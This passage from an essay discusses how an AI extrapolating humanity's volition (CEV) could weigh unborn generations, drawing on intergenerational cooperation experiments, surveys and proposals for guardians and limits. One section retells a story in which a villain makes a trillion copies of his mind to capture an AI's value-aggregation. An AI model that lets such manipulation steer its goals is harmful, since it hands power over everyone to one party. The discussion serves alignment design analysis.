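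Anyone who still finds the total unfair can leave out altruism and count each generation only for its own sake. The fifth generation then gets a weight of 1/32 if direct weights halve with each generation, or the same weight as the living if direct weights are equal. Either way, all the remaining weight is direct. The double-counting objection therefore can't support relying on indirect weight alone, because its remedy is to remove the concern for descendants that indirect weight depends on.

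### Weight that depends on being loved

The orphan example does show a real unfairness. If future people matter only because living people care about them, those whom nobody thinks about have no weight, even though their lives may go just as well or badly as anyone else's.

The weakening of concern over generations is less serious than it sounds, because people share their distant descendants with many others. A person born five generations from now may have as many as 32 ancestors in the generation now alive. If each of them gave that descendant 1/32 of the weight they give themselves, their concern would add up to 1. The total would be lower if parents cared less about each child when they had more children. If every couple has two children and parents divide a fixed amount of concern between the children, the total is 1/32. In both cases, nobody can favour their own distant descendants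 without also favouring those of up to 31 other people. Concern for one's family line therefore becomes concern for a whole population, which should help people whom no one in particular loves.

Living people's concern for their descendants won't help people who have no ancestors in the usual sense, such as artificial minds that an AI might create. Living people might feel nothing for them. That concern also won't help more distant descendants if it runs out after two or three generations, as it may when people can picture their grandchildren but nobody later.

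Descendants can also gain indirect weight from living people's desire to treat others justly, which doesn't require affection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Henry Sidgwick, Ramsey, Rawls and Derek Parfit all rejected "pure time discounting", the view that people's wellbeing counts for less merely because it comes later. If extrapolated humanity reached the same conclusion and acted on it, the fifth generation's wellbeing would count as much as our own. Its protection would rest on a principle, which doesn't fade with distance as affection does. But the living would still have to accept that principle and keep to it even when that required sacrifice.

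### A selfish majority

Living people might not care enough about their descendants. Arbital calls this the "selfish bastards" problem. In its example, 90% of humanity are willing slave-owners, and the AI's sponsors lose every reason they had for sharing power with the majority. They wanted to be fair to everyone, but sharing power would be unfair to the slaves. They wanted to keep the public's support, but in this example the majority never supported the project. They hoped to defer to a wiser process, but the result isn't wiser by their own standards. Bargaining doesn't help either, because the majority would gain too much from slavery for a minority to outbid it.

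Arbital proposes the vote by contributors described earlier, with a second extrapolation if they reject the first. The vote can do only so much, because the AI would ask the contributors' extrapolated volitions only whether the result was too horrible to allow, and would remove any thought that refusing might lead to a better one. The second extrapolation would leave out disregard for others. Arbital describes this as a kind of poetic justice, since people who think it acceptable to override others have no good grounds to complain when others override them.

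This might stop a majority from enslaving its descendants, but not from taking most of the available resources for itself. If later generations were left comfortable but much poorer than they need have been, few contributors would call the result horrible. The contributors would also belong to the generation that gained from it.

Yudkowsky would allow one further safeguard, a "Last Judge" who looks at the predicted outcome and answers yes or no. He would let the programmers switch off a running extrapolation but not steer it. A judge who can only accept or reject an entire future is unlikely to reject it over an unfair division.

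Yudkowsky also argues, more hopefully, that when we call other people rotten, we compare them with something better that we can imagine, and that extrapolation starts from minds capable of such comparisons. But this doesn't show that most people share the critics' better standard. He thinks it unlikely that most people have no wish to be better, but calls his evidence for this worthless.

We have more reason to be optimistic about descendants than about artificial slaves. Many people have children, and even selfish people may expect to live in the future. If the AI extended life by centuries, they would have a strong reason to keep the world in good condition, but much less reason to share it fairly with people born later.

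### Wanting them to be happy and letting them choose

Concern for people's welfare also differs from respect for what they value. A father may love his daughter and still try to choose her religion, her career and her husband. If later generations counted only through living people's concern for them, the AI might give them what their ancestors thought was good for them.

Feng and Ke's model has this feature, because living people judge later consumption by their own tastes. Someone who loves forests wants descendants to have forests, even if those descendants would prefer beaches. This does no harm in the model, where children inherit their parents' tastes, but real children often don't. The problem could be worse if, as Scheffler argues, people need successors to give meaning to their work, because they then have a motive to make sure those successors continue it. A powerful AI could also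 satisfy both wishes at once by making future people happy with whatever the living had chosen for them.

A defender of indirect weight can reply that living people, at least after reflection, would want their descendants to decide for themselves. Few of us would like to live by our great-grandparents' views on marriage, however carefully they had thought about them. Someone who understood how often earlier generations had been wrong would expect to be wrong too. Under Rawls's later rule, people should follow the principle they would want earlier generations to have followed. If they are glad to be free of their ancestors' wishes, they should leave their descendants the same freedom.

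Yudkowsky expects extrapolated humanity to want something like this. He imagines it choosing a small set of background rules that people could understand in a reasonable time, instead of managing the details of their lives. He sees CEV as giving humanity time to grow up. As people became wise enough for their actual decisions to match their extrapolated volitions, control would pass from the extrapolation to direct voting. People born after the snapshot would presumably be among the voters, so their indirect weight would eventually become direct.

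This is the best reply to the objection, but the AI would have to judge when people were ready to vote, using a standard of wisdom taken from the people alive at the snapshot. By the time they voted, it would also have made choices that no vote could undo, such as who was born and which resources were used up.

Living people would probably also limit their descendants' freedom. Yudkowsky imagines a permanent Bill of Rights that would rule out certain "deadly darknesses", and he supposes that people would rather destroy themselves and take back the future they had given their descendants than let such things happen. Most people would agree with some of these limits, such as a ban on bringing back slavery. But the living alone would decide which practices were as bad as slavery and which were merely shocking to people in 2026.

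### What reflection could change

Extrapolation could strengthen concern for descendants. Some people neglect the future because they don't know what their choices will do to it, and an AI could tell them. Others might recognise their indifference to later generations as the same impatience that makes them put off going to the dentist. If they would prefer to be without it, CEV would leave it out. The AI would also model how people influence one another, so those who had thought hard about the future could persuade those who hadn't.

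Extrapolation could not remove every obstacle to concern for descendants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people may be less reliable in meeting obligations to distant generations partly because they don't know who those future people will be or what they will want. An AI could make good guesses about what they will want, but it couldn't identify the particular people who will be born in 2150, because who they are depends on what the AI does.

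More knowledge could also weaken people's concern. People who learned that their descendants would be far richer than they are might see less reason to make sacrifices for them. A man might care less about a descendant five generations away if he learned that the descendant would inherit only about 3% of his genes and would despise everything he had worked for. Another man, knowing himself better, might realize that he talked about future generations mainly to impress his friends. Some people also wish they worried less about the future.

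David Hume held that reason and full information are compatible with any ultimate aim, including a selfish one. If he was right, someone could understand exactly what a policy would do to people in 2150 and still not care. Other philosophers think a fully rational person would have to give future people some weight, but CEV doesn't assume they are right.

Favouritism might survive reflection too. Most parents who thought carefully about it would not conclude that they should love strangers as much as their own children, and CEV wouldn't take away an attachment they were glad to have. In the earlier example, a similar favouritism towards themselves was enough for the living to keep 67 of the 100 units.

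Even widespread and sincere concern might have limited effect, because CEV acts only where people's wishes agree. One person might want to leave descendants a wilderness, another a great civilisation, and a third as many brothers and sisters as possible. All three would want later people to do well, but they would agree on little that could guide the AI. Under the rules that Yudkowsky first proposed, a wish that is hard to predict, or hard to explain to people as they are now, also becomes less able to make the AI act, while keeping more of its power to stop the AI from acting. Concern for distant descendants would therefore do more to stop the AI from ruining the planet than to decide how much of it the living may use up.

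## How much do living people give up for the unborn in experiments and surveys?

People who haven't been born can't take part in experiments, so researchers use stand-ins. One group of volunteers decides how much of a shared resource to take, and a later group gets what is left. As with real generations, the later group can't repay the earlier one or punish it.

### A pool that later groups inherit

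Hauser, Rand and colleagues, in *Cooperating with the future* (2014), put people into groups of five, which they called generations. Each group started with a shared pool of 100 units, and each member could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next group. Otherwise, every later group got nothing. After each group there was an 80% chance of another, so a game lasted five groups on average.

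A fair share was ten units, and 68% of people who chose freely took that or less. But the first group preserved the pool in only 4 of the 18 games that went on to a second group, and no fourth group inherited a full pool. If four people take ten units each and the fifth takes 20, the total is 60 and the pool is gone. If each member independently had a 68% chance of taking ten units or fewer, all five would do so only about 15% of the time.

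The experimenters then changed the rule. Each member voted on how much everybody should take, and all five received the median, or middle, vote. All 20 pools survived in every generation. Using the median explains part of this. Even if people had shown no more restraint than before, at least three out of five would have shown it about 81% of the time. But a pool with an 81% chance of surviving each group has only a 35% chance of surviving five. Voting also increased the share of people who showed restraint to 88%, which raises the chance of a restrained majority to almost 99%. Some people will leave something for later groups only if others in their own group do too, and a binding vote removed the fear that someone else would take it.

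To work, the vote had to bind all five members. When it bound only three, the other two could still empty the pool. In simulations built from participants' decisions, 84% of pools lasted 15 generations when the vote bound everyone, compared with 1.5% when it bound three.

Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023), in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, ran a similar game with 415 people and a limit of 40 units. Groups refilled the pool 16.7% of the time without a vote and 87.5% of the time with one. To separate the effect of the voting rule from its effect on people's choices, the researchers counted choices made without a vote as if they were votes. In simulations, this raised the refill rate from 19% to 33%, while real voting raised it to 90%, so most of the gain came from people choosing differently. When players knew only that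 the limit was between 30 and 50, counting choices as votes had a much larger effect, raising the rate from 8% to 56%, while real voting raised it to 78%.

An AI that extrapolated people's wishes would also have to combine them, and these games suggest that how it did so could decide what later generations inherit. If it gave each living person a share of the world's resources to use as they liked, a few people who took a lot might do most of the damage. Averaging wishes could also fail. If five people vote 10, 10, 10, 20 and 20 on how much each should take, the median is 10 but the mean is 14, and taking the mean uses up 70 units instead of 50.

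CEV's requirement of wide agreement creates a different problem, because a 68% majority for restraint might not be enough. If the AI then did nothing, people would be in the same position as the players in the game where the pools were emptied. Yudkowsky would require less agreement for preventing disasters, but this would help only if extrapolated people saw an empty pool as a disaster rather than a normal result of living well.

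The games are much simpler than the problem they represent. The later generations were other volunteers, alive at the time, and players in the 2023 experiment could earn at most a dollar from the pool. No choice affected who the later players would be. A median vote also doesn't prevent overuse when most people in a group want to take too much. On the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, the 2014 researchers asked whether voting had made more people feel responsible for the future or had only given confidence to those who already did. The change in behavior in the 2023 experiment fits either explanation.

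*Having a stake in the future* (Chang, Kristensen and colleagues, 2021) found that players generally cooperated more when they had a 50% chance of inheriting the pool themselves. The effect disappeared when the experimenters played sounds of people chatting, perhaps because players then imagined a larger group and a smaller chance of benefiting. People whose lives an AI had greatly extended would have a similar stake in the future.

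### One member speaks for later groups

The economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo tried giving later people a voice in the discussion. In an account for the Future Design Research Center, Saijo traces the idea to a dinner in Massachusetts in 2012, where someone pointed out that a mechanism Saijo had just presented left out future people. Saijo suggested having someone negotiate for them. Another guest said the Iroquois already did something similar when they made important decisions, by looking back at the present from seven generations ahead.

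In 2014 Saijo's team tested the idea on 180 students in Japan. Groups of three had ten minutes to choose between 3,600 yen and 2,700 yen and to divide the money among themselves. Choosing the larger sum cut both options by 900 yen for the next group, while choosing the smaller one left them unchanged. In some groups, one member was told to negotiate on behalf of later groups, but was still paid from the present group's money.

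Ordinary groups chose the sustainable option in 7 of 25 cases (28%), while groups with a speaker for later people chose it in 21 of 35 (60%). The speakers also influenced the other members of their groups, 54% of whom favoured the sustainable option by the end of the discussion, compared with 28% of people in ordinary groups. But 10 of the 33 speakers whose final view the researchers could classify favoured the option that harmed the people they were speaking for.

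The speaker made the most difference in groups where at least one member had scored as less generous on a separate questionnaire. When all three members were generous, about half the groups chose the sustainable option whether or not they had a speaker. This gives some support to the view that a representative becomes unnecessary once people care enough, though about half of these generous groups still took the larger sum.

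These percentages come from only 60 decisions in 12 chains of groups, and each group could see its predecessors' choices on a whiteboard. The researchers also suspected that Japanese students might have felt pressure to act as their professors seemed to want. A speaker who makes up a third of the group has far more influence than one representative would have among eight billion people.

*Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* adds evidence that people choose more sustainably when they look at a decision from later people's point of view. It also describes field experiments in which members of the public in urban and rural Bangladesh played Saijo's game. In Japan, researchers have used this perspective-taking in local planning. In one municipality, workshop groups representing a future generation negotiated a vision for the area with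 groups representing the present. This shows that citizens can take on the role, but it is weaker evidence of what they would give up, because agreeing on a vision is a smaller sacrifice than giving up money.

### Which future people?

People's willingness to sacrifice also depends on who they think will benefit. Imada, Inoue and colleagues, in *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* (2025), had 1,393 people play Saijo's game individually. They first sorted the players into two groups by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. When the next player would come from their own group, 58% chose the sustainable option, compared with 49% when they didn't know the next player's group and 41% when that player would come from the other group.

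The stakes were tiny, since the sustainable choice cost 45 pence and only one player in ten received any payment from the game. But a taste in paintings is also a trivial thing to share, and it still made a difference of 17 percentage points. In a second study, 1,781 Japanese participants imagined playing the game, with no real money involved. They were more willing to choose sustainably for future Japanese people than for future people whose nationality they didn't know, and least willing for future Chinese people.

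A larger study by Law, Amormino and colleagues, *Social discounting outpredicts temporal discounting in intergenerational judgment*, found a similar pattern among 5,801 students at 35 universities in 12 countries. The students' judgments about future people's interests were more closely related to how much they discounted the interests of socially distant people than to how much they discounted later rewards.

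People more often endorse favouring their own group than being impatient, so extrapolation might remove impatience more easily. Favouring one's own group could be especially harmful to later generations that had changed their religion, their language or their own minds, because living people might no longer see them as part of the group.

### How far concern reaches

Surveys can cover much longer periods than games can. In *Intergenerational altruism and climate policy preferences*, Agneman, Henriks and colleagues (2024) asked 1,615 adults in Sweden to divide imaginary resources among people living today, in 2100, in 2300 and in 2500. On average, respondents gave a disproportionate share to people living today, and gave each later group less than the one before.

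A model with an extra drop in concern between the present generation and all later ones fitted the answers slightly better than a model with a steady decline. If that pattern is right, living people are more even-handed between people in 2300 and people in 2500, where they have nothing to gain, than between themselves and everyone later. An AI might then rely on their judgments to divide resources fairly among later generations, but not to decide how much the living should keep.

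The answer depends heavily on how researchers ask the question. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,876 Americans in five studies for *Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship*. When asked how many future generations people should consider when making collective decisions, most participants gave answers averaging about nine, although some very large numbers raised the average. In another study, participants rated their moral concern for each of the next 50 generations from 0 to 3. Among the majority who cared less about more distant people, the average rating fell below 1 at the eighth generation, about 200 years from now.

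The researchers describe this as almost no concern, but the average rating for the eighth generation was 0.92, nearly a third of the maximum. About a fifth of participants showed roughly equal concern for near and distant generations on a separate questionnaire, and this group's average rating for the fiftieth generation was still above 1. But participants gave up nothing by rating a generation highly, because they could give full marks to every generation.

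People show much less concern for future generations when they have to take it away from other groups. In *Cultivating multigenerational moral expansion*, Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025) gave Americans 100 points of moral concern to divide. On average, participants gave 66 to family, friends and acquaintances, 15 to animals and plants, and 11 to strangers and people in need. The remaining 8 or 9 or so were for all future generations together and included any points given to rocks and other lifeless things. In five other countries, future generations received about 10.

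In the earlier example, each generation counted half as much as the one before, so all later generations together had as much weight as the living. These respondents gave them far less. But dividing points of concern is different from dividing resources, and someone might give most points to their family and still refuse to let the family ruin the planet.

*Future Generations Hold the Lowest Moral Standing*, a 2026 journal article, reports 15 studies in which future people consistently received less concern than unpopular groups of living people, animals and plants. This was true whether or not participants had a limited amount of concern to give, and even among people who usually care a great deal about future generations. Animals may have ranked higher perhaps because they already exist and can be pictured. These ratings cast some doubt on the idea that goodwill protects descendants better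 than it protects farm animals, although people's behaviour towards animals is probably better evidence than their ratings.

In a newer, more hopeful survey, Law and Syropoulos (2026) report that most Americans, whatever their politics, say they care about people living centuries from now. Because they rarely hear one another say so, they may underestimate how much others care. If so, better information might have some of the effect that the binding vote had in the pool experiment, because people who would make sacrifices only if others did too would learn that many others were willing.

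### Does argument raise concern?

The experiments that come closest to extrapolation give people something to think about and then measure their concern. Law, Young and Syropoulos asked participants to imagine dropping a glass bottle on a forest path and hearing a child approach, and to consider whether it would matter when the child cut herself, next week or a century later. Participants then read that future people's lives have as much value as ours and that we have a duty to protect them, and spent two or three minutes writing about what they could do.

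The exercise raised concern for future people by about a quarter of a standard deviation in the United States when participants didn't have to divide a fixed total among groups. In Argentina, Australia, the Philippines, South Africa and the United Kingdom, 5,605 people had to divide 100 points. The exercise raised future generations' share from about 10 points to 11, while the share for family and friends fell by about two points. The increase for future generations was statistically significant in three of the five countries.

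Some of the American participants instead imagined leading a government committee for future generations and wrote a speech. This also increased their concern for future generations, but more people seem to have dropped out of this longer task, since those who did it made up 26% to 28% of the final sample instead of the expected third. If those who cared least were the most likely to leave, the exercise would look more effective than it was.

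In the study of 50 future generations, a similar exercise extended the average reach of people's concern from 250 years to 1,000, although the average level of concern rose by only about a third of a standard deviation. When concern declines slowly over many generations, a small increase moves its cut-off point much further into the future.

The Swedish researchers told half their participants how many descendants they could expect over the next 250 years and had them divide resources among generations. They then asked them about four climate policies, each of which would raise participants' own costs. This group's support for the policies was about 0.4 points higher on a ten-point scale than that of people who answered the policy questions first. The effect appeared only among women and non-binary participants.

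These changes are all in the direction a defender of indirect weight would hope for. But participants heard only one side. Nobody told them that their descendants might be much richer than they are, or that parents may reasonably put their own children first, and an extrapolation would have to consider those arguments too. Participants could also see which answer the exercise favoured, and may have wanted to give it. There is little longer-term evidence, although earlier work by Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) found that the exercises could also increase donations to causes that benefit future people.

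*Intertemporal Empathy Decline* (Coleman and DeSteno, 2024) found in four experiments with 4,698 people that participants felt less empathy for somebody suffering in the future than for somebody suffering now. Where the researchers also asked about the pain itself, participants expected it to be equally bad. They weren't making a factual mistake that an AI could correct, so facts alone may not close this gap in empathy. Imagining the future person's suffering did lead participants to value later generations' welfare more, so vivid experience might help.

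### From three minutes to an extrapolation

These researchers all measured what present people choose or report, sometimes after a few minutes of reflection, rather than an extrapolated volition. If three minutes of argument adds one point in a hundred, fifty years of thought might add many more, or the extra point might disappear within a week. Longer reflection might also reverse the change, once people had heard the counterarguments and seen what they would have to give up.

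The studies also leave out the fact that, unlike living people, future people may or may not exist depending on what we choose. Participants decided how much to leave for people whose existence they took for granted. An AI acting on their wishes would also have to decide whether more people should exist, and choose between worlds with different inhabitants. Someone who would give 20 points to the people of 2150 might have no settled view about whether there should be two billion or twenty billion of them.

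The biggest gap is that the researchers asked how much people care, but not how much they would like to care, which is what the clause in CEV about being more the people we wish we were depends on. The 2025 survey of Americans comes closest to an answer. Participants felt some obligation towards about twice as many future generations as they felt concern for. People who accept a duty to their distant descendants without feeling much for them might wish they felt more, or might prefer to be rid of the duty, and researchers could ask them which.

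## How could future people be given weight of their own?

Experiments and surveys don't firmly establish that living people, even after long reflection, would leave their descendants a fair share. Designers who didn't want to depend on that would need a rule precise enough for an AI to apply. The extrapolation base could include the people they expect to be born, or the people who would have been born without the AI. Designers could also give a guardian a fixed share of the decision, set limits on what the AI may do, or give young people extra votes.

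Political theorists have compared such arrangements for parliaments since the 1990s. International IDEA's *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* (2026) attributes governments' neglect of later generations mainly to short electoral cycles, politicians' incentives and the difficulty of working out exactly what those generations' interests are. An AI does not run for election, but it would find those interests just as hard to work out.

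### Counting everyone we expect

The simplest rule gives each expected future person the same weight as a living one. With 8 billion people alive and 80 billion expected, the living hold 8/88 of the total, or about 9%.

If 80 billion future people each had the same weight as each of the 8 billion people alive today, the living would hold about 9% of the total. If the 80 billion arrived in ten generations of 8 billion, each generation would have that same share, and nobody would count for less than anybody else. The living would lose control of the world to people who don't exist yet, but to call that unfair, we would need a reason why the living deserve more than an equal share. One practical reason is that they could refuse to build the AI, and they are more likely to refuse if it offers them 9% than if it offers them half.

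A more serious problem with the rule is that 91% of the weight rests on guesses about what unborn people will think. If 70% of the living favour a policy, it still needs the support of just over 48% of future people to win a majority. If all of the living favour it, it needs just over 45%. An error of a few points in the AI's estimate could therefore matter more than the known wishes of everyone alive.

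CEV's rules would reduce this problem. Yudkowsky discounts wishes that are hard to predict, so 80 billion people whose opinions the AI could barely guess would have much less than 91% of the power to make it act. They would keep most of their weight on the few things nearly all of them would predictably want, such as not being poisoned.

The number of expected people also depends on what the AI will do, which brings back the circularity described earlier. In the choice between Earth and the planets, the living favoured Earth by 5 billion to 3 billion, and each outcome created people who preferred it, either 10 billion on Earth or 30 billion settlers. Let q be the probability the AI assigns to humanity staying on Earth before it counts the votes. The expected votes, in billions, are 5 + 10q for Earth and 3 + 30(1 − q) for the planets, so Earth wins only if q is above 0.7. The AI's initial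 estimate would therefore decide the result. An AI that started with an 80% chance of humanity staying would conclude that humanity should stay, while one that started at 60% would conclude that it should leave.

Small chances of enormous populations make the rule even more unstable. If the AI assigned a 1% chance to an octillion people living one day, the expected number of future people would be 10²⁵, and people alive today would have less than a quadrillionth of the total weight.

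### Winning by creating voters

A short story from 2010, written as a challenge to CEV, shows how somebody could exploit any rule that gives each person equal weight. A villain, Dr. Evil, learns that a rival's AI will begin extrapolating humanity's values in a week. He can't build his own AI in time, but he can scan his brain and store it as software. He makes a trillion copies and gives each a slightly different experience, in case identical copies count only once. The copies are so similar that they compress into a small archive. If the AI counts each copy as a person, the other 8 billion people together have less than 1% of the weight.

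The trick works even if the base includes only living people, provided that stored minds count as living. Counting expected people makes it easier, because a group only has to convince the AI that it will create the copies. Suppose the AI expects 80 billion future people, and one group then makes a credible plan to create 100 billion software people who share the group's opinions. They would make up 53% of the total of 188 billion, which includes the 8 billion people alive today, so the group could win.

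Readers of the story suggested several fixes. The AI could treat very similar minds as one voter, but ordinary people who agree with one another might then lose votes too, while a handful of eccentrics kept theirs. It could also weight people by how many hours of distinct experience they have had. A 40-year-old has had about 350,000 hours, so a trillion copies with one new hour each would have less weight than 3 million 40-year-olds. But Dr. Evil could match 8 billion 40-year-olds by running every copy for about four months. A month-old baby would also have only 1/480 of a 40-year-old's vote, which would nearly exclude the small children whom Arbital deliberately includes.

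People might also create voters without meaning to cheat. A scientist could copy herself a trillion times to test a trillion hypotheses, planning to merge the copies afterwards, and the snapshot might be taken before she does. Later writers on digital minds think an advanced civilisation might create vast numbers of them as workers inside AI systems or in research simulations. An AI that counted them all would give most of the power to whoever was running the most of them at the time, but ignoring them all might exclude people with as much at stake as anyone.

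It is also hard to say what makes copying illegitimate. Groups that had many children in the twentieth century have more members in today's base than groups that had few, and nobody proposes to correct for that. Copying is probably different because it is faster and easier to control. Children take decades to raise and often end up disagreeing with their parents.

### Counting people who would have lived anyway

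The designers could defend against such tricks by taking the list of voters from a future that the AI's decisions can't alter. Evelyn, the mother of many children in the comment beneath Arbital's article, wants to give weight to the people "who would have existed in future generations". This could mean the people who would have been born if nobody had built the AI.

The AI would forecast that world once and keep the list of people in it, so the result of the vote could not change who the voters were. Under the United Nations' medium projection, 9.3 billion people born by 2100 would join the 8.3 billion now alive, who would keep about 47% of the weight. If births then continued at 110 million a year until 2200, that share would fall to 29%. The rule doesn't specify a cutoff year, so the designers would have to choose one.

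Nearly all the people on the list from distant generations would never be born. As calculated earlier, even if the AI altered only one conception in ten, only 4% of the fifth generation would be people who would have existed without the AI. Suppose that without the AI, humanity would have stayed on Earth, and the 10 billion people born there would have wanted to live on other planets. With their votes counted, humanity would move to the planets by 13 billion to 5 billion. Those 10 billion people would then never exist, and the 30 billion settlers who had to live with the decision would have had no vote.

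People who never live have nothing to lose from a bad decision, so it is hard to see why they should decide anything. They might still be useful as witnesses. The AI would not have shaped their tastes, so their approval of an outcome would not simply reflect an upbringing designed to produce it. But a sample of a few thousand would serve that purpose about as well as 9 billion, and witnesses don't need votes. This defence supports having the AI consult the forecast population to check its conclusions, but it doesn't justify giving that population half the votes.

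Who would exist "without the AI" also depends on the forecast. When Yudkowsky proposed CEV, he thought the likely alternative to a carefully built AI was a careless one that would kill everybody. If he was right, there would be no future generations without the AI, and the rule would leave only the living in the base. Under a forecast of an uneventful century, the base would include future people too. Designers could therefore choose the forecast that gave the answer they wanted. Yudkowsky describes a similar practice, in which programmers search through acceptable starting points for the one that suits them best. He calls it gerrymandering and would allow them about three tries.

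Someone could still manipulate the list by changing the forecast. For example, if Dr. Evil would have made his copies with or without the AI, they belong on the list. The designers could prevent most of this manipulation by basing the forecast only on data from before anyone knew about the rule.

### A guardian with a fixed share

If a guardian speaks for all later people together, the AI doesn't need to know how many there will be. For example, the guardian might have 30% of the weight in the decision and the living 70%, whether 10 billion people are born or 10 trillion. Copies made after the snapshot wouldn't increase either share, though copies made before it could still hold most of the living people's 70%.

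How much power a guardian gets from a given share of the vote depends on the voting rule. In the choice between Earth and the planets, 62.5% of the living prefer Earth. If a guardian with 10% of the vote backs the planets, Earth still wins by about 56 to 44, but if the guardian has 30%, the planets win by the same margin. Under majority rule, a guardian with 30% can defeat any majority of the living smaller than about 71%, while one with 5% can defeat only majorities smaller than about 53%. If the AI needs 80% agreement before it acts, a guardian with 30% can block every proposal, even when the living are unanimous.

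Nobody has a good way to choose the guardian's share. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (2010) notes in *Representing Future Generations* that seats for future generations can't be proportional to their numbers, so proposals simply pick a quota, typically two seats. He objects that this undermines the equal representation the seats are supposed to serve. Equal shares would give the guardian half if the living and everyone later are two parties to an agreement, but 91% if each of ten later generations is a separate party. If the living set the share themselves, a generous generation would grant a large one and a selfish generation almost nothing, so the guardian would be weakest when later people most needed one.

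The guardian must also get its values from somewhere. In 1996 the political theorist Andrew Dobson proposed reserving seats in parliament for representatives of future generations. Only members of environmental organisations could stand for these seats or vote in the elections for them. This "proxy electorate" would vote on behalf of future people, on the assumption that its members care about later generations and know a lot about the environment. If a representative did the job badly, the proxies would elect someone else next time.

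In *Electoral Design, Sub-Majority Rules, and Representation for Future Generations*, the philosopher Kristian Skagen Ekeli (2016) raises several objections to letting environmentalists elect representatives for future people. Environmentalists would have two votes each and everyone else one, although Dobson suggests that they could give up their ordinary vote in exchange. Other people also care about future generations, whose interests include pensions and public debt as well as forests. Ekeli assumes for discussion that the representatives would hold 5% or 10% of the seats, and he argues that so few could not stop a short-sighted majority, though they could supply information and trade votes on minor issues for support on important ones.

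An earlier proposal by Ekeli would give every citizen a second vote for parties founded to protect future people. Ekeli (2009) admits in *Constitutional Experiments* that this may not work, because voters might use both votes in much the same way. The article also discusses the political theorist Tine Stein's idea of an ecological council that could delay harmful laws. Parliament would elect the council's members for a single nine-year term, so that they needn't worry about popularity. Ekeli expects the parties in parliament to choose their own supporters, making the council a copy of parliament.

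All these proxies would already be in the extrapolation base, so letting environmentalists choose the guardian would give some living people extra votes in posterity's name. That might improve the result, since the extra votes would go to people who care about future generations. But Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey warn in *Enfranchising the future* that representatives whom the represented can neither appoint nor dismiss may use the position to pursue their own agenda. An AI could remove conscious deceit by extrapolating the guardian's values too, but it could not remove the guardian's sincere belief that people in 2150 will want what the guardian wants.

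Thompson would give the guardian a narrower job. We don't know whether people in 2150 will want national parks, but we can assume they will need some way to decide. He therefore proposes that present people act as trustees of the democratic process, not of future people's welfare in general. At a minimum, they should leave later citizens as much capacity to decide things together as they have themselves. He adapts this minimum from John Locke's rule that a person may take land if "enough, and as good" remains for others. In a more demanding version, present people should increase later citizens' control as far as they can without reducing their own.

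A trustee of this kind would ask whether people could still change course afterwards, rather than vote for Earth or the planets on the settlers' behalf. It would probably accept a permanent rule that protected open debate, because Thompson allows constraints that a majority needs to make competent decisions. But it would oppose permanently banning a way of life if the only reason was that people in 2026 found it shocking. The argument doesn't depend on which people exist, because the trustee protects a capacity rather than particular individuals. The AI could still make people content to leave every decision to it. They would then keep a capacity they never used, and the trustee would have to decide whether that was good enough.

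Thompson's model for such a role is the tribunes of ancient Rome, who stood outside the ordinary business of government and protected the common people. They could veto laws and force the legislature to consider their own proposals. Modern equivalents might be an expert commission or a randomly chosen assembly of citizens, like the one that considered electoral reform in British Columbia. Experts would know more, but ordinary citizens would more plausibly resemble those of the future. An AI could extrapolate the values of a random sample of people after asking them to take on the trustee's role. Saijo's team similarly asked students to speak for later groups, though some of them still chose against the people they represented.

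### Limits instead of votes

The designers could also protect future people without giving anyone a vote on their behalf. The AI would follow the volitions of the living unless doing so would threaten basic interests that any future person would have, or require an irreversible step.

Some interests of future people are fairly safe to assume. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey list physical needs, human rights and autonomy as candidates other theorists have proposed. The list is harder to apply than it looks, because respecting people's autonomy generally means respecting whatever preferences they turn out to have, and people who had altered their bodies might have different physical needs. Still, assuming that people in 2150 won't want chronic disease takes much less guesswork than predicting their politics.

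Yudkowsky's rules for CEV already include a version of the limit on irreversible steps. The AI should leave unpredictable decisions open and heed a predicted "no" more readily than a predicted "yes". Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky doesn't think this justifies filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but he thinks it probably justifies stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. He meant this reasoning to apply to the later selves of living people, but it works just as well for people born later, whose wishes are at least as hard to predict.

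Whether it is better to wait before making a permanent change depends on how likely later people are to want it and how much is lost by waiting. Suppose people alive today want to build cities on an untouched planet, which would change it permanently. Later people will gain 10 units if the planet is as they prefer and nothing otherwise. If there is a 60% chance that they will prefer cities, building now gives them 6 units on average. Waiting until they can choose gives them 10, minus any loss from the delay, so waiting is better if that loss is less than 4. If the chance is 95%, waiting is better only if the loss is less than half a unit.

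Delay can do serious harm, which may be irreversible. If an AI could prevent most deaths but waited ten years to be sure later people would approve, then at the 2025 rate more than 600 million people would die in the meantime. Even doing nothing determines who will be born. A ban on all irreversible steps would therefore forbid every option, so the designers would have to say which losses matter most.

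Ekeli's later proposal doesn't require settling this in advance. One third of a parliament's members could delay a law until after the next election, or demand a referendum on it one to two years later, if they believed it threatened serious harm to posterity. They would have to present a plausible case, which the law's supporters would then have to rebut. A constitutional court would resolve disputes and could reject requests it thought were merely tactical. The majority would still make the final decision, but Ekeli expects it to propose laws the minority can accept in order to avoid delay.

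In an extrapolation, the 62.5% who prefer Earth could use this power to delay settling the planets, and the 37.5% who prefer the planets could use it to delay a permanent ban on leaving. A twenty-year delay would let about 2.7 billion newcomers be counted directly, and the designers could go further by admitting every generation as it is born. But the minority using the power would be living people, so it would strengthen future people's indirect weight, not replace it. Ekeli accepts that the power is of little use when a short-sighted majority permanently holds more than two thirds of the seats. Yudkowsky's selfish 80% would be such a majority, with opponents well short of the one-third threshold. Lowering the threshold to a fifth would help those opponents, but it would also let any fifth of humanity delay the rest if it could present its own interests as those of future people.

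Any limit in the first version of the AI might be a mistake. Yudkowsky guessed that at least three out of ten would be wrong. If each limit has a 30% chance of being wrong, ten limits have only a 3% chance of all being right, while two have a 49% chance. This supports a very short list, such as a basic minimum and a delay before irreversible steps. Yudkowsky also came to worry that rules requiring too much agreement would make it hard to replace the programmers' first attempt with something better. A limit that later people could remove would do less damage if it were wrong.

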